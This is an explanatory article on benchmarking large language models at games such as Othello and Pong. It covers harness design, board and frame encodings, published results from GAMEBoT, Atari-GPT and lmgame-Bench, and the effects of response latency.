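# Evaluating large language models as players of board and arcade games: prompts, scoring and results

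## Othello, Pong and the loop in which a language model plays them

A language model is a program trained to continue text. It computes which fragment is likely to follow the words it has received, appends one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that have been further trained to follow instructions. Although this procedure is not specific to games, a language model can play chess, Othello or an Atari game if someone describes the position in words and finds a move in the reply. In recent years researchers have used such games to measure how well the models reason.

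The result of a match depends on both the model and the harness, the program that describes the position to the model, reads its reply, checks the move and updates the game. The same model can play better or worse under a different harness, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the harness works.

### Why evaluators turned to games

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers. As scores rise, such a test eventually stops separating good models from better ones. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answered 96.7% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A high score may also reflect memory, because models learn from text that developers collect across the web, and that text often includes the test questions. Prominent tests have this problem too. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer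 measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support from a coding test that it had published in August 2024, calling it "increasingly contaminated".

One alternative is to have people compare two models' answers, which keeps the questions fresh but makes the result subjective. Games avoid that problem because their rules determine the winner. Google made this argument in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, its August 2025 announcement of Kaggle Game Arena, a public site where models play against each other. It also argued that games do not saturate as question lists do, since the difficulty rises with the strength of the opponent.

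Lin and colleagues estimate that Othello has about 10^28 possible positions, so a model can have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training, and most positions it faces should be new. This argument works well for the middle of a game but is weaker at the start, because human experts memorize openings. *Othello* (Rose, 2005), a strategy book by the 2001 world champion, mentions people who have played whole games from memory. The argument is weaker still for small games such as tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 positions.

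A win may owe little to good play. Lin and colleagues point out that a model can write nonsense and still name the right move, or play sensibly for most of a match and lose through one blunder. Poker adds the luck of the deal, which *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) lists among the things a model has to overcome. Othello has no cards or dice, so chance enters through the randomness in how a language model picks its words and through the opponent's mistakes, which can be large. At the launch of its arena, Google conceded that a specialized chess program such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". A match between two language models could therefore be a match between two weak players, in which the winner blundered less.

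Playing more matches evens out the luck, but the opponents are still weak, and a win rate doesn't show the reasoning behind any single move. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a paper on games with hidden information, reports that all of Game Arena's rankings are based on outcomes such as wins, chips or votes, not on the quality of the reasoning behind them.

GAMEBoT, which Lin and colleagues presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is an attempt to meet this objection. Its eight games are Othello, checkers, tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, the Atari games Pong and Surround, Texas hold'em poker, and a negotiation over how to divide a set of items. Lin and colleagues tested 17 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Every pair of models played 20 matches of each game, with each model going first in ten, and a player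 that chose its moves at random served as a baseline. Both players in a match received identical prompts, which contained the rules, strategy advice and a few questions about the position, with answers that a program could check. Those models are now several generations old, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The design is still more relevant than the ranking, and anyone can examine it in detail because the full prompts are public.

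### The loop

An ordinary program runs the game and stores its state, which is everything about the current position needed to continue play. For Othello, that is the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. On each turn, the harness, which connects the game to the model, converts the state into text and puts it in a prompt, along with anything else the designers want to include, such as the rules or a list of legal moves. The model replies with text. The harness searches the reply for a move, a step called parsing, and checks whether the move is legal. If it is, the game program applies it and computes the new state. The other player then takes a turn, and the cycle repeats until the game ends.

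*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) describes a typical implementation. It uses OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games, which tracks the state and applies the rules. The prompt contains the position, the legal actions and, for some games, a summary of earlier moves. It ends by asking for a reply with two labeled fields, `reasoning` and then `action`. This order is meant to make the model reason before it commits to a move, instead of justifying the move afterwards. That helps, but it can't guarantee that the move follows from the written reasoning. The harness then extracts the action from the reply, checks that it is legal, updates the rewards and logs the result.

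Designers differ over what should happen when a move fails the check. The chess harness documented in *Game Arena* (2026) gives the model a second attempt after an illegal or unreadable move. It adds one line to the prompt, stating that the move was not legal and asking for another, but does not explain what was wrong or list the legal moves.

A language model keeps no record of earlier turns unless the harness includes them in the new prompt, so each prompt must contain whatever the model needs to choose a good move. The model can misread the board, reason badly about a board it has read correctly, or choose a good move but write it in a form the harness cannot parse. A loss alone does not show which of these errors occurred.

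### Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, share an 8×8 board and a set of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns are labeled A to H and rows 1 to 8. The game starts with two discs of each color in the four central squares, and Black moves first.

A player moves by placing a disc that outflanks at least one opposing disc. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* define outflanking as placing a disc so that a row of the opponent's discs has one of the player's own at each end. The row can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal and as short as one disc, but it cannot contain a gap. All outflanked discs, in every direction, must be flipped to the player's color. A player who can outflank a disc must move, and a player who cannot forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player has a legal move, usually because the board is full,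 and the player with more discs wins.

On Black's first turn in GAMEBoT, for example, black discs are on D4 and E5 and white discs are on D5 and E4. The harness writes the board into the prompt as a grid of `B`, `W` and `0` (for an empty square) and adds Black's legal moves, which are C5, D6, E3 and F4. If the model reasons about strategy and finishes with "Chosen Move: (F,4)", the harness extracts the coordinates and checks that F4 is a legal move. The game program then places a black disc there. The white disc on E4 flips because it lies between black discs on D4 and F4, and Black leads by four discs to one. White's prompt then shows the new board and three legal moves, D3, F3 and F5.

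This starting position is a mirror image of the official one, in which the black discs are on D5 and E4. The strategy is the same either way, but the coordinates of memorized openings change. The Rose opening, for example, starts with F5, which is legal under the official setup but outflanks nothing on GAMEBoT's board. A model that recited the usual opening instead of reading the grid would make an illegal move on its first turn.

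Flipping as many discs as possible is a reliable way to lose at Othello, though beginners tend to do it because the player with the most discs at the end wins. Four ideas explain why it fails, and any serious Othello evaluation draws on them.

Corners are the first priority in Othello because a disc there can never be flipped. The opponent has to get on both sides of a disc to flip it, and a corner has no far side. Discs of the same color that run along the edge from that corner can't be flipped either, and Rose calls all such permanent discs stable. An opponent can take a corner only after someone has played next to it, so the adjacent squares are dangerous, especially the one diagonally inside the corner.

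Competent players take those squares only when forced, so the skill lies in leaving the opponent no other moves. A frontier disc is one that borders an empty square (players usually leave edge discs out of the count), and mobility is the number of legal moves a player has. A player's frontier discs are the ones the opponent can outflank, so a player who flips a long wall of discs on the outside of the position gives the opponent many moves and keeps few. In one of Rose's examples, White has nine legal moves and picks the one that flips nine discs. This raises Black's legal moves from seven to seventeen. After Black's reply, White has two moves left, and both give away a corner.

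Rose also tested a position in WZebra, an Othello program, which rated it about two discs in White's favor. When Rose gave White an extra turn, which would help in most games, the rating shifted to almost nine discs in Black's favor. After more free turns for White, Black's advantage reached nearly 35 discs. Each additional white disc had lengthened White's frontier and used up White's remaining moves.

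In Othello, the number of discs on the board is a poor guide to who is winning until late in the game, so a model that plays to maximize it before then is using a poor strategy. The availability of corners and the number of legal moves each player has are much more informative, and a short program can compute both exactly.

### Pong

Pong is a simplified version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen, the ball bounces off the top and bottom walls, and a player scores by getting it past the opponent. In the two-player version that GAMEBoT adapts, the scorer receives a reward of +1 and the other player −1, according to the *Pong* documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software most researchers use to run Atari games. The foundation also documents a single-player version, in which the computer controls the left paddle.

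Playing Pong well depends mostly on predicting the ball's path. While the ball is approaching, the player works out the height at which it will arrive, allowing for any bounce off a wall, and moves the paddle there. Hitting the ball near the paddle's edge sends it back at an awkward angle. While the ball is moving away, it is sensible to wait in the middle of the screen. The emulator, a program that imitates the old console, accepts six actions in Pong, including the fire button. GAMEBoT's prompt allows only three: 0 to stay still, 1 to move up and 2 to move down.

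The emulator's output is less convenient than an Othello board. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments*, a general guide to the Atari games, the player's program can receive a color picture of 210 by 160 pixels, a grayscale version of it, or the 128 bytes of the console's memory. It also receives the reward. None of these gives the ball's position in text, such as "the ball is at height 136", so a harness for a model that reads only text has to extract the coordinates first, as GAMEBoT's does. A single frame, whether a picture or the numbers extracted from it, is also not enough to choose a move, because it does not show which way the ball is traveling. GAMEBoT's example prompt contains three consecutive frames.

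Atari games can also be memorized. They are deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game, and a program could do very well by memorizing one good sequence and ignoring the screen. The Farama Foundation describes two countermeasures. The emulator can repeat the previous action instead of the player's new one, which happens with a probability of 25% in the current version. It can also hold each chosen action for a random number of frames. Holding an action for several frames is called frame skip, and in the current single-player Pong the number is fixed at four.

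The two games test rather different skills. Lin and colleagues report that an Othello match lasts 63 turns on average and a Pong match 144. (Othello starts with only 60 empty squares, so their figure probably includes forfeited turns.) They list three possible actions for Pong and 64 for Othello, one per square, though usually only a small fraction of those are legal. An Othello move can flip discs in eight directions, and a corner lost early stays lost for the rest of the match. Each decision in Pong takes only a little arithmetic, and a mistake loses at most one point.

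The games also differ in their order of play. In Othello the models take turns, and the position does not change while one is deciding. In Pong both models move their paddles at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice before replying. A slow reply is no disadvantage in Pong, because the emulator advances only when the harness passes it the next actions. If a turn in Lin and colleagues' count is one step of the game, an average Pong match needs about 288 replies from the two models together, more than four times as many as an Othello match.

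## Writing the Othello board into a prompt

A text-only language model receives an Othello board as a string of characters, and the designer of the harness decides how those characters represent the 64 squares. Designers have tried a grid of symbols, a list of squares with their contents, a list of the moves so far, a compact code and, for models that accept images, a picture. All of these can describe the same position, but some require much more work from the model than others.

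### One position in four notations

Take the game from the previous section, in which Black opened with F4 on GAMEBoT's board, and suppose that White replies with F3. The new disc and the white disc on D5 trap the black disc on E4, which flips to white. It is now Black's turn, and the legal moves are C5, D6, E3 and F2. As a grid, with labels added for human readers, the position looks like this:

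```
  A B C D E F G H
1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
2 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
3 0 0 0 0 0 W 0 0
4 0 0 0 B W B 0 0
5 0 0 0 W B 0 0 0
6 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
7 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
8 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

A person immediately sees the diagonal of white discs from F3 to D5, but a model receives the rows one after another as a single sequence. If A1 is square 1 and H8 is square 64, the three white discs are on squares 22, 29 and 36, so neighbors on this diagonal are seven places apart. Vertical neighbors are eight places apart, and neighbors on the other diagonal are nine apart. H3 and A4 are next to each other in the sequence, although they are on opposite sides of the board. To work out what a black disc on E3 would do, the model has to follow lines like these in every direction. Below E3 there is a white disc and then a black one, so E4 flips. To the right there is a white disc and then an empty square, so F3 does not flip.

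A list of coordinates and contents removes the counting:

`(F,3):W (D,4):B (E,4):W (F,4):B (D,5):W (E,5):B`

Each disc is now listed with its coordinates, and two squares are adjacent if their letters and their numbers each differ by at most one. The model still has to search the list for every square along a line. It also has to infer that unlisted squares are empty, unless the harness lists all 64 squares, which takes at least 448 characters, compared with 64 for the bare grid.

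The move history is the shortest form, and the one that leaves the most to the model:

`F4, F3`

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a paper on teaching language models chess, notes that a legal sequence of moves is enough to determine the position. But the model has to know the starting position and replay every flip. The disc on E4 started white, turned black after the first move and turned white again after the second, although neither player placed a disc there. The model also has to work out who made each move, because players sometimes forfeit a turn. In *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a hobbyist programmer compares this kind of reconstruction to blindfold chess.

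The compact code squeezes the grid into one line:

`8/8/5W2/3BWB2/3WB3/8/8/8 B`

Slashes separate the rows, digits count consecutive empty squares, and the final letter gives the player to move. Chess programs use a similar code, Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN). *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) adapts it to a four-in-a-row game with black and white pieces, and the version above does the same for Othello. The model has to expand `5W2` into five empty squares, a white disc on F3 and two more empty squares before it can look for lines. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) gives a worked chess example that expands the code row by row and lists the square of every white piece before following a bishop along its diagonals.

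Before a model reads a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens of one or more characters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study that trained models on chess, reports that the tokenizer merged some strings of pieces in the compact code, such as `PPP`, so rows of equal length had different numbers of tokens. The researchers chose a grid partly for this reason, but late in training they found a similar flaw in it. A dot at the end of a row merged with the line break into one token, while a pawn and the line break took two. They recommend putting a space before each line break.

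It is unclear whether any of this changes how well a model plays. In the same study, an untrained baseline model scored about equally with three board formats, and the researchers chose one by inspecting the replies. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained two small models on chess with either the compact code alone or the code plus the move history, and found similar performance. Both results come from weak players, whose larger mistakes could easily have hidden a small benefit.

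### GAMEBoT's grid

Lin and colleagues give the model the Othello board as "a state matrix representing the current game board", an 8 by 8 array of `0`, `B` and `W`. The prompt identifies squares by column and then row, as in (D,4), and omits all earlier moves.

The notation isn't uniform. The strategy advice describes an edge of the board in labeled pairs, beginning `(A,1):0 (B,1):0 (C,1):B`, which the model has to connect with the matrix. GAMEBoT's checkers prompt numbers both rows and columns from 0 and puts the row first. The printed Othello template doesn't state which color the model is playing, so the harness presumably supplies that with the board. A model that got its color wrong in the position above would consider White's moves, C4, D3, E6, F5 and G4, none of which is legal for Black.

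An Othello prompt can leave out the move history without losing anything the rules require, because every move adds a disc and so no position can recur. Chess positions can recur, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking them, points out that even FEN, which has extra fields for castling and other special moves, omits the earlier positions needed to judge a draw by repetition.

A model that sees only the current board has no memory of the match. It can't notice that its opponent keeps grabbing as many discs as possible, and it can't continue a plan from its previous turn unless it finds the same plan again. *A Harness for LLM Chess* keeps each model's earlier reasoning in the prompt for this reason. Its programmer thinks the games look more purposeful as a result, but did not measure the effect. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a chess benchmark, tested including a list of previous moves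 and found that it made no difference or slightly hurt. Omitting the moves helps an evaluator because a model can't recognize a memorized opening from their sequence, and a bad move can't be the result of losing track while replaying them.

### A comparison of formats from 2024

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (Topsakal, Edell and Harper, 2024) compared three prompt formats. A player that moved at random and seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, played 2,310 matches of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 by 15 board). One prompt listed the squares each player occupied. Another showed the grid in rows such as `eXe`, with `e` for an empty square. The third attached a picture of the board, which Llama 3 70B could not accept.

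A move was invalid if it was unreadable, off the board or on an occupied square. After an invalid move, the harness prompted the player again with an explanation of the mistake. It disqualified a player that made too many invalid moves, with a limit of three in tic-tac-toe, six in Connect Four and fifteen in Gomoku. The counts below are totals from the published results and cover only matches between two language models.

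| Matches that ended in disqualification | List | Grid | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 1 of 210 | 12 of 210 | 66 of 150 |
| Connect Four | 5 of 210 | 85 of 210 | 71 of 150 |
| Gomoku | 30 of 210 | 149 of 210 | 140 of 150 |

Models did much worse with the grid than with the list, especially on larger boards. Many of the invalid moves were on occupied squares, as one would expect from a player that misreads the board. In Gomoku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 94% of its matches as first player with the list. With the grid, only 11 of its 35 matches as first player ended in a win for either side. In tic-tac-toe, its rate of missed winning moves rose from 9% of valid moves with the list to 21% with the grid, and its rate of missed blocks rose from 20% to 28%.

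Pieces never change color in these three games, so a list of a player's moves is also a list of that player's pieces. In Othello, the two lists differ after the first move because moves flip pieces, so these results don't show that GAMEBoT should have used a list. The grid for the three games also had no spaces or labels, which may have caused the tokenizer problems described above. The prompt told the models to reply with only a move, and it did not list the legal moves. GAMEBoT asks for written reasoning and supplies the legal moves, so its models had more chances to catch a misreading. All of these models are from 2024, so their results, especially their trouble with pictures, may not apply to current models.

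### Predicting the next board

Choosing a good move requires both an accurate picture of the board and good judgment. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested only the first in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave models the complete rules of a game as code, in a language designed for programs that play unfamiliar games. The language describes a position as a set of facts, such as which disc is on a square and whose turn it is. The models had to apply moves and write out the resulting facts, and a conventional program computed the correct answer.

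The study covered 35 games, including Othello, and four models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In one task, the model received a position and one move. In another, it received only the rules, which define the starting position, and a list of up to ten moves to apply in order, so this task tests whether the model can read a move history.

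Świechowski and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. The overlap measure, known as the Jaccard index, divides the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number that appear in either. The six discs and the player to move in the example position above make seven facts. If a model gave one disc the wrong color, its answer would share six facts with the correct one, out of eight different facts, for an overlap of 0.75. The other measure is the share of answers that are exactly right, so this answer would count as wrong. An unreadable answer gets zero on both.

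These are the Othello results:

| Model | One move from a given position, exact | Five moves from the start, overlap | Five moves, exact | Ten moves, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0.906 | 75% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0.836 | 45% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 75% | 0.711 | 65% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.613 | 0% | 0% |

Every exact score in the Othello results is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 test cases per cell, so the gap between GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash at five moves is only about four cases. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B is far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro never misapplied a move to a position it could read, but its tracking of the board failed in a quarter of the five-move sequences and half of the ten-move ones, which cover only the opening of a game that lasts about sixty moves.

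The overlap scores help distinguish kinds of failure. After a single move from the start, Llama 3.3 70B had no exact answers and an average overlap of 0.714, or 5/7, which is the score for getting one of six facts wrong (five discs and the player to move). This would fit a model that placed the new disc each time but did not flip the one it had trapped. On the same task, GPT-OSS 120B was exactly right in 30% of cases, but its average overlap was only 0.323, so its wrong answers had almost nothing in common with the correct ones. Misreading a square or two would give a much higher score, so unreadable answers are a more likely explanation.

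Models are trained on a lot of text about Othello, so they might rely on familiar words like "cell" instead of following the rules in the prompt. To test this, Świechowski and colleagues repeated the five-move task after replacing the game's terms with numbered placeholders such as `term12`, unrelated dictionary words, or random strings of letters and digits. They kept the logic of the rules the same.

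Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact score in Othello fell only from 75% to 65% when placeholders or random strings replaced the original names, but it fell to 5% with dictionary words. With any of these replacements, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 45% to at most 10%, and GPT-OSS 120B dropped from 65% to zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero even with the original names. Misleading words seem to be worse than meaningless ones, and across all 35 games dictionary words also produced the lowest average exact score for every model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference between the original names and random strings across those games was not statistically significant. So it could mostly follow the rules as written, while GPT-OSS 120B depended heavily on familiar names.

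### How far misreading explains a weak move

GAMEBoT's prompt supplies the current position, so misreading the board is unlikely to explain a weak Othello move by a model as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model applied single moves to Othello positions without an error, even when it had to work from code. If a harness supplied only the move history, a model could lose track of the board and then be unable to choose moves sensibly.

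Misreading the board is a more plausible explanation for weak play by the models Lin and colleagues tested. These included Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, which never produced a fully correct Othello position in the one-move test. Some of their weak moves probably started with a misread board, but GAMEBoT used only one board format for Othello, so its results can't show how many.

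Misreading the board can't explain all of the models' errors. One GAMEBoT question is whether the player can take a corner immediately. A model can answer it without looking at the board, by checking the list of legal moves for A1, A8, H1 or H8, yet several models did very badly on it.

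## Giving the model Atari frames as numbers or as images

An Othello harness can copy the board into the prompt because the game program stores it square by square. The Atari emulator instead produces an image about sixty times a second. A Pong harness can either look up the positions of the ball and paddles and write their coordinates as text, or send the image to a model that accepts images, which then has to find the ball itself. Lin and colleagues used coordinates for GAMEBoT, while Waytowich, White and colleagues (2024) used images in *Atari-GPT*.

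### Coordinates from the emulator's memory

The console's 128 bytes of memory held everything a game needed to store, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong. A program can therefore read the ball's height from the right byte without processing the image. In 2019 Ankesh Anand and colleagues published a guide to which bytes hold which objects in a range of Atari games, and Lin and colleagues followed their method for Pong and Surround.

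Each frame becomes a line of labeled numbers, such as `'ball_x': 71, 'ball_y': 136`. The example in GAMEBoT's Pong prompt contains these three frames:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 71 | 75 | 79 |
| Ball, height | 136 | 144 | 152 |
| Model's paddle (at 140), height | 66 to 82 | 62 to 78 | 59 to 75 |
| Opponent's paddle (at 20), height | 111 to 127 | 117 to 133 | 125 to 141 |

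Every line also gives the heights of the two walls, 16 and 176. Larger numbers are higher up, the reverse of how computers usually number the rows of a picture, so the prompt has to include an explanation.

The right move in frame 3 depends on the ball's direction, which only the earlier frames show. Here the ball is rising to the right, so it will bounce off the upper wall and reach the model's paddle at height 78, and the paddle should move up. If the ball were falling to the right at the same speed, it would arrive at height 30, and the paddle should move down.

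Two frames are enough to give the ball's direction unless it bounces between them. Suppose the ball is climbing eight units per frame and the prompt shows it at heights 164, 172 and 172, because it hit the wall at 176 after the second frame and came back down. The last two frames look like level flight, and only the first shows that the ball had been climbing. GAMEBoT's worked solution calculates the path from the last two frames, so a model that copied it here would predict that the ball arrives at height 172 and put its paddle in the wrong place.

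The prompt doesn't specify how far the paddle moves per action. That distance depends partly on frame skip, because the paddle keeps moving while the emulator holds the action. If each action moved the paddle four units, a model that kept correcting until the paddle's center was at exactly 78 might alternate between 75 and 79 indefinitely.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the prompt's questions about the ball better than any of the other 16 models, scoring 0.97 out of 1. But its average match result was only 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4o. In the videos and logs, they saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet trying to center its paddle on the ball, although the prompt suggests hitting it near the paddle's edge. Frame skip sometimes made exact centering impossible, so the paddle oscillated around the target and occasionally missed.

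A model that receives coordinates doesn't have to interpret an image. To play Pong, it only has to do some arithmetic, choose among three actions, and stop moving the paddle once it is in the right place. Even so, GPT-4o, the best of the 17 models at Pong, won none of its 20 matches against an agent that had learned the game through trial and error, and lost at least 17. The method also works only for games whose memory someone has already decoded.

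### Atari-GPT and the image route

Waytowich and colleagues tested four models that accept images, all now several generations old: GPT-4V Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The models played Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Alien, Ms. Pac-Man and Frogger. The harness enlarged each frame to 512 by 512 pixels and sent it with the two previous frames and the model's replies to them. The model returned two labeled fields, its reasoning and then the number of an action. If the action was invalid, the harness prompted the model to correct it.

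The emulator held each action for eight frames, twice the usual four, to reduce the number of calls to the model. A run lasted 1,000 actions, or 8,000 frames, a little over two minutes of play. Each model played each game four times, and Waytowich and colleagues averaged the totals.

The Pong prompt has a flaw that could have lowered the models' scores. It lists the six actions under the emulator's own names, which include RIGHT and LEFT but not up or down. Pong paddles move only vertically, and the prompt doesn't explain that RIGHT moves the paddle up and LEFT moves it down. A model could work this out by comparing the pictures with its earlier replies. GAMEBoT instead labels its actions "Move Up" and "Move Down".

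### Scores below −21 and the human-normalized score

A game of Pong ends when one player reaches 21 points, so the worst result of a single game is −21. Waytowich and colleagues restarted the game whenever it ended and kept a running total over 1,000 actions. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku both averaged −26, equivalent to losing one game 21–0 and trailing by five points in the next. The identical averages suggest that −26 is the lowest possible score in this setup, which a player would get by never hitting the ball.

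Raw scores are hard to compare across games, since 500 points is dismal in Ms. Pac-Man and close to human level in Space Invaders. The usual remedy is the human-normalized score, which places a random player at 0% and a human at 100%:

human-normalized score = (player's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Pong, GPT-4o averaged −22.5, worse than the random player's −20. The human averaged 2, so GPT-4o's normalized score is (−22.5 + 20) / (2 + 20), or −11.4%.

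Waytowich and colleagues calculate their averages differently, and their paper doesn't explain how. Adding 26 to every Pong score and then dividing each score by the human score, without subtracting the random player's, exactly reproduces their figures for three of the four models. The last column below recalculates the averages with the standard formula.

| Player | Pong score | Pong, normalized | Average of seven games, as reported | Average of seven games, standard formula |
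|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 100% | | 100% |
| Trained agent | −8 | 54.5% | | |
| Random | −20 | 0% | | 0% |
| GPT-4o | −22.5 | −11.4% | 23.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4V Turbo | −25.25 | −23.9% | 18.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −26 | −27.3% | 12.4% | −0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −26 | −27.3% | 8.5% | −4.1% |

The choice of formula changes the conclusion. Under the reported method, the random player would get 12.0%, about the same as Claude 3 Haiku and more than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Waytowich and colleagues conclude that the models generally did better than random play, except at Pong. That holds for the two GPT models, but Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash were no better than random on average.

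The trained agent's score of −8 is also odd, because it was a deep Q-network, a program that learns a game from its score, and these usually beat Pong's built-in opponent easily. It had probably learned with a shorter frame skip, so holding each action for eight frames may have handicapped it as well. If so, part of the models' poor result comes from the harness's coarse control rather than their reasoning.

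### Recognizing objects without locating them

Waytowich and colleagues also tested what the models could see. They showed nine models one screenshot from each of the seven games and from an eighth, Basic Math. They asked each model to list the key elements, describe their relative positions, recommend the next move, and name the game. Human graders compared the replies with a prepared answer key. For Pong, the key puts the orange paddle at the top left, the green paddle in the middle on the right, and the ball at the top in the center.

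GPT-4o did well at listing the elements in a frame, recommending a move and naming the game, but noticeably worse at describing positions. The other models showed the same pattern. A model that can identify the ball but not locate it can't play Pong, so Waytowich and colleagues suggest that weak spatial reasoning partly explains the low scores. They accepted any recommended move that didn't cost a life or points, so the good marks for strategy are weak evidence of good play.

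The paper didn't test its explanation by giving the same models coordinates. GAMEBoT comes close to that test, since GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku played Pong in both studies. With coordinates, GPT-4o had the best average match result of the 17 models, and even Claude 3 Haiku, at −0.32, did better than the random player's −0.53. With images, both did worse than random. The comparison is imperfect because GAMEBoT's prompt also explained strategy and gave the actions sensible names, and its models played each other instead of the game's own program. Still, a model that can calculate a bounce probably loses to random play because it misjudges where things are or which way its paddle will move.

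### What happens while the model is thinking

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku took two to three seconds to reply, and GPT-4V Turbo took five to seven. The emulator paused during each reply. At two seconds per reply, 1,000 actions take more than half an hour but cover only two minutes of Pong.

Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, a study of simulated rescue robots, argue that freezing the simulator in this way overestimates slow planners. Their alternative is to measure each reply and then advance the simulator by the number of frames that would have passed:

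frames lost = reply time in seconds × frames per second, rounded up

The agent stands still during those frames while everything else moves. In Pong at 60 frames per second, a two-second reply would take 120 frames, or 15 of Atari-GPT's actions, and a seven-second reply would take 420 frames. The two models that scored −26 lost a point about every 300 frames, so GPT-4V Turbo's reply would often have arrived after the point was over.

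Pausing the game hides this delay, especially for models that think longer. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds per reply, with a faster decision model called Jev. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six game types. But 19 seconds is 1,140 frames of Atari play, so a model that takes that long between actions can't control a Pong paddle while the game keeps running.

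Since 2025, several groups have built tests in which the game keeps running while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compares reactive agents, which limit their reasoning to answer quickly, with planning agents, which reason at length and act late. An agent called AgileThinker does both at once, and it consistently beat agents that used only one method as tasks got harder and time got shorter. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) has a real-time mode in which the agent repeatedly checks the state and acts on it without waiting for a turn. Complicated commands take longer to carry out, and an agent can send several commands together to save time.

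*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) reports that current agents do poorly even in simple games under mild time pressure, and proposes training them on live interactions instead of paused ones. The training separates observing from acting and introduces time pressure gradually.

When a game runs in real time, the score also depends on the speed of the network and the provider's servers. Waytowich and colleagues found that providers' limits on how often a customer could call a model made real-time experiments impossible in 2024. Pausing the game is therefore reasonable for comparing the quality of decisions, but the resulting score is not evidence that the model could play at normal speed.

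### Switching parts of the harness on and off

Atari-GPT used a single harness, so it could not measure how much the harness contributed. Lin and colleagues compared prompts, but only in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Hu, Huo and colleagues built a harness with parts that they could switch on and off for *lmgame-Bench* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026). The measurements here come from an earlier version of that paper (2025), which tested 13 models on six games. None of the games is an Atari game, but the problems are the same.

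The harness has three modules. The perception module turns the screen into text. For games on a grid, it reads the positions from the game program and lists them, as in "Box at (2,3)". For Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 model describes the picture. The memory module adds recent states and actions to the prompt, along with o3's short reflection on how the last move went and what to do next. The reasoning module turns long thinking on or off for models that support it.

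Ten of the models accept images, so they could play both with and without the harness. These are their average scores:

| Game and what the score counts | Random player | Without harness | With harness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy Crush: candies removed in 50 moves | 116.5 | 91.7 | 309.2 | 0.002 |
| Sokoban: boxes pushed onto targets | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.014 |
| 2048: merged tiles, on a logarithmic scale | 100.4 | 96.3 | 114.1 | 0.042 |
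| Ace Attorney: correct actions before five mistakes | 0 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 0.043 |
| Tetris: pieces placed plus ten per line cleared | 10.2 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 0.049 |
| Super Mario Bros.: distance traveled | 987 | 1,408 | 1,697 | 0.181 |

Without the harness, the average model did worse than random play at Candy Crush and 2048. With it, 86.7% of game runs beat the random player. The 2048 score is ten times the base-2 logarithm of the merged total, so the 17.8-point gain with the harness means that the total more than tripled.

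The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the harness had no effect. *lmgame-Bench* counts p-values below 0.05 as significant, and five of the six games meet that threshold. Running six tests raises the chance of a false positive, and the usual correction lowers the threshold to about 0.008, which only Candy Crush meets. The paper calls these results preliminary because most models played each game only three times, and o1 and o3 generally played once.

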